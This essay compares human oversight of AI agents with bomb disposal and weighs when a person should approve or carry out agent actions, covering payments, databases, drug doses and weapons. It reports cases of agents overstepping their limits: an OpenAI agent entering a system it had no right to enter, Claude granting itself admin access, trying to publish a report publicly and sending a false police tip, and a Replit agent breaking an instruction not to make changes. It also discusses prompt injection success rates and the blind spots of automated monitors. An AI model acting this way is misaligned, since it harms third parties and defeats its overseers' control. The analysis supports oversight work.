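Some agent actions, like an explosion, cannot be undone, though they usually do far less harm. Nobody can unsend a tip that a detective has read, or make data secret again once an outsider has copied it. Backups saved Lemkin's records, but they would not have helped the Philadelphia police.

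Agents also meet situations that their developers did not prepare them for. In the cybersecurity tests, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, which encouraged Claude to assume that whatever it encountered was simulated. But a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A bomb disposal team may also be wrong about what it is facing, but it treats a suspicious object as live until it has evidence otherwise.

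The closest parallel between bomb disposal and the use of AI agents is that both involve hostile input. Bomb makers plant dummies and redesign devices to defeat the usual procedure. People who attack AI agents hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, which security specialists call prompt injection. These attackers have more influence than a bomb maker, who can't change a robot's instructions by leaving an object in the road.

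Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 of these attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode. By the 3/n rule, 720 independent attempts without a success would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4%. But repeated attempts at the same attack are hardly independent, and counting only the 72 attacks raises the bound to about 4%. Attackers who studied auto mode might also find attacks that the 72 did not cover. In a separate test by the safety company Apollo Research, auto mode missed 12% of simulated attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

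The parallel with bomb disposal is weaker for agent mistakes that are detected late, because everyone nearby knows at once when a render-safe procedure sets off a bomb. These incidents are more like mines a clearance team missed, which may go unnoticed until someone steps on them. The delay matters because people can reverse a mistake only if they find it in time.

### Where agents differ

A company can often restore its files from a backup after a mistake, but a bomb disposal team can't undo an explosion. The company can also have an agent try a change on a copy of a system before anyone applies it to the real one. Trying the change first lowers the chance of an error, and a backup makes recovery more likely, so both weaken the case for manual control.

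Rehearsal helps only if the agent can't affect anything outside the rehearsal. The Medicare breach, the false police tip and the cybersecurity incidents all took place during training or testing. When it disclosed the tip, Anthropic said it had already switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

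AI agents also act far more often than any bomb squad. The US Navy team in Iraq made 328 bombs safe in about six months, while OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. If an agent did something harmful once in a million runs, it would do so about 1,000 times in a billion runs.

With such numbers, people can't practically check everything afterwards. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, a first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Reading those at one minute each would take a person working 2,000 hours a year about 77 years. Anthropic had Claude review them instead, and Claude found no further incidents as serious as the first four. This result is reassuring, but a model may share some blind spots with the agents it checks.

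The most basic difference between an AI agent and a teleoperated robot is that the agent has to interpret its instructions. A teleoperated robot may lose its signal or swerve into a wall, but it can't treat an order to look at a package as permission to open it. In pursuing a legitimate research task, the OpenAI agent entered a system it had no right to enter. Anthropic classes most of the behaviour it reported in October as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

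Some of Anthropic's staff have seen milder versions of this. One employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. In another case, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped both actions.

More detailed instructions would help, but it is hard to list everything an agent should not do. Anthropic had told Haiku never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny notes that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A police officer would probably call a false murder tip destructive, but Haiku evidently did not apply the rule that way. Lemkin's instruction not to make changes was much clearer, but the Replit agent still broke it.

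### Why experienced users stop approving each step

If lower stakes explain why programmers stop approving each agent action while bomb technicians keep control, a calculation should show when stopping makes sense. Suppose that one permission request in 1,000 is dangerous and that reading each request takes five seconds. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, stops one for about every 7,400 requests, which takes about ten hours to read. That is too long to spend preventing damage that could be fixed by restoring a backup in an hour, but it is worthwhile if the command would destroy the only copy of a company's records.

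The result also depends heavily on the quality of the review. A reviewer who caught 90% of dangerous commands would stop one for every hour and a half of reading. People may therefore drop approval because reviewers catch so little, even where the stakes are fairly high.

If users were mainly responding to the stakes, they would keep more control over risky actions, and some of the evidence fits this. Anthropic had Claude rate groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. About 7% of interruptions came from people who wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or releasing the software. These people were a little like a bomb technician who lets the robot drive to the bomb and then takes the controls.

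But Anthropic chose the published examples because they rated unusually high on either risk or autonomy, and choosing them this way can make the two look more opposed than they are. The group with the highest risk score also scored 8.0 for autonomy, although many of the riskiest actions were probably security tests.

Other findings are hard to explain by the stakes. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The commands had not become any safer, so fatigue or habit is a better explanation. A user who switches off all permission requests lets the agent delete a database as freely as it renames a file. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks aren't obviously safer, so the gap probably arises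 because they have too many steps to approve one by one.

Experienced programmers also have a track record to judge by, whereas no bomb technician has watched software disable 750 real bombs. A programmer who has completed 750 sessions without a disaster has fairly good evidence that disasters are rare in that kind of work. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the risk is 0.4% per session. But those sessions may not have included hostile web pages or work on a live database, so the record is a much weaker guide to the risks there.

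Software is also unusually easy to check. Programmers can run the code, compare versions and review the result before releasing it, so they can catch many errors without approving each step. Anthropic expects people to give up approval more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Even for software, it advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

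The two groups also differ in who makes the choice and whom a mistake harms. A bomb technician follows an organisation's written procedures and may be close enough to be hurt. A programmer can often switch off permission requests alone, and may be thinking mainly about files that a backup would restore. The Philadelphia police and the Australian agency had no say in how much freedom the agents had on their websites.

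Lower stakes and reversibility therefore seem to explain part of the contrast, and fatigue, the number of steps and a longer track record seem to explain the rest. A better test would compare how often the same experienced users approve reversible and irreversible actions. Anthropic's two articles report approvals and irreversible actions separately, so they can't show whether people slow down when a mistake would be permanent.

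## Which agent actions a person should carry out

An organisation would soon run short of people if they had to carry out every irreversible action for its AI agents. It can decide which actions need a person by asking four questions in order.

1. Can anyone make the action reversible, or limit how much it affects? If a mistake would then do little harm, the agent can act alone. If somebody has to notice the mistake before reversing it, the agent can act, but someone must review the result in time.
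2. Does a person have time to act? If not, the organisation can let the agent act within limits that people set beforehand, or it can accept that nobody will act. It should choose whichever does less harm on average.
3. Does the agent have a representative track record? If it has done about as well as a person under similar conditions, it can act, and people can review a sample of its work.
4. Would approval catch the agent's errors? If reviewers catch enough of them in tests, a person can approve each action. Otherwise, a person should carry it out.

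Sometimes the person doesn't know enough to act safely either. If waiting is less dangerous than guessing, nobody should act yet, and someone should set a time to reconsider.

Reversibility comes first because making an action reversible is often easier than adding a person, and it helps even if that person is careless. People have to decide how much harm counts as little and how many errors are too many. They also have to ask the questions about an action in its setting, since the same command can be harmless on one computer and dangerous on another.

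| Action | Usual outcome | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a live database | Agent acts with later review, if it can only hide the data for a fixed period | A person carries out permanent erasure |
| Sending a large payment | Human execution | The agent makes small payments to known suppliers alone |
| Changing a drug dose | Human execution | An insulin pump adjusts doses alone within set limits |
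| Isolating a computer under attack | Agent acts with later review | A person decides for equipment that other people's safety depends on |
| Sending a routine email | Agent acts with later review of a sample | A person approves or writes sensitive messages |
| Releasing a weapon | Human execution | Software fires at incoming missiles; nobody fires at an uncertain target |

### Deleting a database

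A person doesn't always have to carry out the deletion of the live database behind a company's website, because the company can often make deletion reversible for a time. The system can hide the data immediately and erase it 30 days later, so that anyone can restore it in the meantime. The company can then let the agent hide data, as long as someone reviews each deletion before the 30 days are over.

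Thirty days may be too short. Staff who use a database only for the annual accounts may not notice within that time that it is gone, and developers took up to 72 days to discover the agent incidents of June and July 2026. A company also can't rely on a backup until someone has successfully restored data from it. Even a quick recovery may not undo all the harm, because customers who could not reach their records for a day have still lost that time. The company has to judge whether it is acceptable to impose that risk on them.

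A person should carry out permanent erasures, such as when the law requires a company to destroy customer records. These deletions are designed to be irreversible, so a mistake can't be undone. They are rarely urgent, and few companies do them often enough to give an agent a track record. The person should open the database, check that nobody is still using it and run the command themselves.

To ensure that only a person can erase data, the agent's account must lack permission to do so, and the agent must have no way of acquiring it, such as finding an administrator's password in a file or giving its own account a more powerful role. Forbidding the agent to erase data isn't enough, as the Replit incident showed. An administrator who stays logged in on the computer where the agent works may accidentally give it that permission.

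Removing this one permission limits the agent only slightly, because it can still look for unused databases, list the programs that depend on them and draft the command.

### Sending a large payment

An agent can make most payments itself if its spending is limited. If it can pay only known suppliers, up to a set amount, the worst possible loss is easy to calculate. The limit has to cover the total as well as each payment, because an agent restricted to $1,000 at a time could still send $500,000 overnight in 500 payments.

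A large payment to a new account is much harder to make safe, because the bank may not be able to recover the money once the recipient has moved it. In a common fraud, a thief poses as a supplier and emails the company new bank details. If the agent takes the account number from that email, the payment will match the invoice, and a person who compares the two before approving the payment will find nothing wrong.

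A person who copies the agent's account number into the bank's website won't notice if it is wrong. Critics of human execution are right that such copying only adds delay. The person has to check the account number against information the agent did not supply, for instance by calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had. If the supplier doesn't answer, the company should not pay yet.

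The call isn't worthwhile for every payment. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 2,000 requests is fraudulent, that a call catches 80% of the frauds, and that it costs $20 in staff time. For a $400,000 payment, the call prevents an average loss of $160, eight times its cost. For a $5,000 payment, it prevents an average loss of only $2. The call pays for itself above $50,000, so a company with these figures could set its threshold there. A small firm that would go bankrupt after losing $30,000 might reasonably set a lower one.

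### Changing a drug dose

In a hospital, an agent might read a patient's records and propose a new dose of a blood thinner. The wrong dose can cause fatal bleeding or fail to prevent a fatal clot. Software that rejects doses outside a safe range would stop many tenfold errors, but it would miss a dose that is normal for most people and wrong for someone with failing kidneys. A clinician usually has time to think, but asking them to approve the agent's dose is a weak safeguard, judging by the doctors who missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages.

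If a person carried out this action, the clinician would work out the dose before seeing the agent's answer and then enter their own figure. The software can compare the two doses and prompt a recheck if they differ. If the clinician and the agent are each wrong in 1% of cases and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in about 2% of cases, and both will be wrong in only 1 case in 10,000. The comparison misses an error only when both arrive at the same wrong dose, which would happen in only some of those cases.

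The clinician's and the agent's errors will be related if both rely on the same outdated weight in the patient's record. The clinician then has to weigh the patient again, because redoing the arithmetic with the old weight would give the same wrong answer.

A stronger objection is that the agent may be better than the clinician. Many people with type 1 diabetes already wear an insulin pump that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose about every five minutes without anyone's approval. Nobody could approve every change, especially while asleep, and requiring approval would harm the people it was meant to protect. The pump gives a single drug within set limits, and its manufacturers can test it on exactly that task.

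The pump's track record isn't evidence that a hospital agent can safely choose among hundreds of drugs. But the hospital can gradually build a record for the agent by comparing its doses with those of clinicians. If the agent makes fewer serious errors than clinicians with a particular drug, the hospital should let it set that drug's dose, because continuing to require a clinician would injure more patients.

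### Isolating a computer under attack

When software detects an attack on an office laptop, it can cut the laptop off from the network before the attacker reaches other machines. Waiting for a person's permission can cost much more than a false alarm. Suppose that one alert in ten is real, that waiting half an hour for an analyst lets a real attack do $50,000 of extra damage, and that wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work. Waiting then costs an average of $5,000 per alert, while isolating the laptop immediately costs an average of $180. Isolating it immediately is cheaper unless fewer than about 1 alert in 250 is real.

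An analyst can reconnect the laptop later, so the agent doesn't need an especially good record either. But isolating a computer that runs a hospital's laboratory could do serious harm. If a false alarm there cost $100,000, immediate isolation would cost an average of $90,000 per alert, and waiting for the analyst would be much cheaper. The organisation therefore needs people who know what each machine does to list the ones the agent may not isolate.

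The agent also needs a limit on how many machines it can isolate. Otherwise, someone could fake the signs of an attack and trick it into shutting down the whole company. A limit of 20 machines an hour would prevent this, but it would also slow the response to a real attack on 100 machines. The right limit depends on how likely each kind of attack is, which security staff will often have to guess.

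### Sending a routine email

An agent can send meeting reminders on its own if the company limits who can receive them and holds each one for a minute so that someone can cancel it. Nobody can reliably take back an email once someone has read it, but a mistaken reminder does little harm. A person can read a sample of the reminders later.

Requiring approval for every message would make the company less safe. If an agent sends 200 emails a day and each takes 20 seconds to read, the reviewer spends more than an hour a day on them. The reviewer will probably tire, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done, and may then approve an important message without reading it.

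A person should send any email that dismisses an employee or includes medical records, even though the agent could send it in the same way as a routine one. A person should also send messages to outsiders if the agent has just read an untrusted web page or file, since a prompt injection could make it leak confidential data. The company can also prevent that leak by blocking the agent from writing to outsiders after it has read such material.

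Even when an agent takes thousands of actions a day, a person may have time to carry out the ones that could do serious harm. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 0.8% of them are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, a person would need nearly seven hours to carry out all 80 irreversible actions at five minutes each. But many of the 80 would be minor emails that don't need a person. If eight could do serious harm, a person could carry those out in 40 minutes. An organisation that can't spare that time could run fewer agents, since a staff shortage doesn't make an untested agent any safer.

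### Releasing a weapon

Commanders can restrict where and for how long a weapon operates, but they can't undo a death it causes. Whether a person has time to act depends on the situation. A warship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so it makes sense to let software fire at fast objects heading for the ship, provided that friendly aircraft stay away. An attacking force more often has time to wait and look again.

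A representative track record is hard to get because enemies disguise themselves and civilians move around. The Patriot crews in Iraq also showed that approval can work badly when people have little time and no independent information. When an attack could kill people, a person should therefore identify the target using evidence beyond the software's assessment, then release the weapon. The software should be unable to release it alone. If the operator can't confirm the target, nobody should fire yet, though commanders may have to weigh that delay against the danger to their own troops.

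The distinction between approving an action and carrying it out is less clear for weapons. The July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with small drones in June 2025. Operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could keep flying and detonate by themselves after losing their radio link. This is close to human execution, as long as the drone can't switch to a target the operator didn't choose.

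The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that could carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to attack each target the drone found. The value of this human approval depends on what the operator can see besides the drone's report.

An approval can also become outdated. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones to attack a group of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones are allowed to hunt them one by one, or whether the commander would be responsible if they hit something else. Ordinary agents can have the same problem if a person approves a payment on Monday and the agent sends it on Friday, after the bank details have changed. An approval should expire after a set time, or as soon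 as an important fact changes.

Some people object that a country that insists on human control will lose to one that doesn't. Some weapons can already attack without an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, and Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, as autonomous. The objection is persuasive for missile defence, where a slower side may not survive, but weaker for attacks on people, because firing sooner doesn't help if the target is wrong. Even so, commanders whose radio links are jammed will be under real pressure to let weapons select targets without an operator.

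### Operator and Amazon's return of control

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser for its user, in January 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes how the agent and its user divided the work. The user took over to enter passwords or payment details. Operator was supposed to ask for approval before significant actions, such as placing an order or sending an email. It also declined some tasks, including banking transactions and decisions about job applications, leaving them to the user.

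When users take over, they carry out one small step themselves, which mainly protects secrets. OpenAI said that Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what the user typed. But once the user has logged in, an agent can work inside the account, where it may be able to do much more harm than mistyping a password. Operator's refusals also came from training. Training should be more dependable than an instruction from the user, but a model can still misjudge which tasks it should refuse. If the account has no permission to transfer money, such a mistake can't lead to a transfer.

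According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the Operator agent made mistakes on about 13% of standard tasks when it did not ask for confirmation. About 5% of tasks had a serious mistake, such as an email to the wrong person. Confirmations cut these rates by about 90%. That would justify having a new product ask before it sends any email, although users as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would get far less protection.

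OpenAI later moved Operator to a newer model, o3, with extra training on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. The o3 version still asked before completing transactions and refused the riskiest tasks. On high-risk sites such as email, OpenAI also required the user to supervise the agent in "Watch Mode". Like any monitoring job, this works only while the user stays alert. OpenAI also added an automated monitor that paused the agent if the screen showed signs of hidden instructions.

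Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, lets developers separate proposing an action from carrying it out. An agent built with its Bedrock service normally sends the details of an action to code that performs it. AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information* explains that developers can instead have the agent return those details to their own application, so that the agent can't perform the action through Bedrock.

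The developer decides what happens next. The application could show the details to a person, who checks them and carries out the action. But AWS's *Agents for Amazon Bedrock* shows developers how to handle the returned request in code, and an application that immediately runs every request gives the agent as much freedom as before. "Return of control" therefore doesn't necessarily return control to a person. It gives developers a convenient point at which to involve someone, but this is a safeguard only if the agent has no other way to take the same action.

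### Article 14 and Microsoft's draft code

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, policing and some medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on their output, override or disregard that output, and stop the systems safely. For most systems, the article doesn't require anyone to approve each action, let alone carry it out.

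The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exemptions for police and border authorities. This is a demanding form of approval, but it may not catch errors if both people see only the same blurred picture.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A company agent that deletes files or pays suppliers would usually not count as high-risk, so the company has to decide for itself which actions to reserve for people.

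A stop button is useful only if a person can press it before the harm is done. If an agent sends ten emails a second and its supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice a mistake, the agent will have sent 200 emails before the supervisor presses the button.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models also emphasizes being able to stop them. The draft is meant to guide the models' development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) that models must accept being shut down and fail a task rather than work around the rules. That addresses the persistence that Anthropic reported in Claude.

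Microsoft's draft code of conduct also bans certain actions (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). A ban shapes how a model behaves but doesn't remove its access to anything, so Microsoft's customers would still have to withhold the permissions for any action they wanted a person to carry out.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This is looser than requiring a human in the loop, which is how the policy is often described. Just Security explains that operators don't have to be in constant control, though they must follow the laws of war, safety rules and military doctrine. In 2016, American diplomats told the United Nations that the right level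 of judgment varies with the situation.

The directive distinguishes weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets on its own once activated. The directive calls it operator-supervised if an operator can monitor and halt it. Senior officials must give most autonomous weapons an extra review before development and again before use. The exceptions include operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases and ships from attacks that leave little time to react, the situation in which the case for automatic firing is strongest.

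The directive may soon change. The department issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update it again and ordered annual reviews after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The deadline passed in early September, but the department doesn't seem to have published a new version. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can steer and control.

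*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved a defence bill on 10 June that emphasises human judgement and ultimate human responsibility. The bill also urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", and 42 states jointly called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. Neither phrase makes clear whether a person must fire the weapon, approve its target or only be able to stop the attack.

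CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the rules should treat the whole process of finding, choosing and striking a target as a weapon system. That would help because a rule about who presses the button leaves a gap. If software has chosen the target and supplied all the evidence, the officer who fires is in much the same position as the clerk who copies out the account number the agent supplied.

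| Rule or design | What it requires of people |
|---|---|
| Operator | Execution for entering passwords and payment details; approval for orders and emails |
| Amazon's return of control | Nothing, unless the developer adds a person |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to override and stop high-risk systems; approval by two people for remote biometric identification |
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" judgement; operators select the targets of semi-autonomous weapons |
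| Microsoft's draft code | Mainly the ability to stop the model |

### Evidence for changing who acts

An organisation can gather evidence safely by letting the agent propose actions it cannot carry out. Staff make each decision without seeing the proposal, and someone later compares the two and investigates every difference. The comparison should include unusual cases and fraud attempts planted as tests. High scores on a general test of ability are a poor substitute, because staff can learn little from them about how the agent handles this company's suppliers or the thieves who imitate them.

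A company needs more evidence before it delegates an action to an agent if a mistake would lose more money. Suppose a mistaken payment would lose $20,000, a staff member makes such a mistake once in 10,000 payments, and the staff member's work costs $20 per payment. Delegation is then worthwhile if the agent's expected error rate is below 0.11%. If the company starts with no opinion about the agent, it would need to see about 900 representative payments without an error. For payments of $400,000, it would need about 6,700. A company that makes 20 such payments a month would take 28 years to collect that evidence, so it should probably keep a person in charge of them.

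A serious weakness of trials without real power is that thieves have less reason to attack an agent that can't pay anyone. The company should therefore begin with small real payments and raise the limit in stages. It should also measure how quickly staff notice and reverse mistakes, since better recovery can also justify delegation.

A single error can reverse the decision to delegate. If the agent made one after 900 payments without an error, its expected error rate would roughly double and exceed the limit for $20,000 payments. The company would then need about 900 more payments without an error before delegating again. It may need fewer if staff find and fix the cause, but they have to test the fix on new cases.

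The company should also take an action back from the agent when the conditions behind the evidence change, even if nothing has gone wrong. A new model, tool or kind of fraud can make the old record less relevant. If the agent is allowed to act because people can reverse its mistakes, a failed attempt to restore a backup is a good reason to stop it. If a person approves the agent's actions, and reviewers begin to miss more planted errors, a person should carry out the action instead.

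The company can take back control quickly if it only has to remove a permission, and if staff still make some large payments themselves and can recognise a suspicious one.
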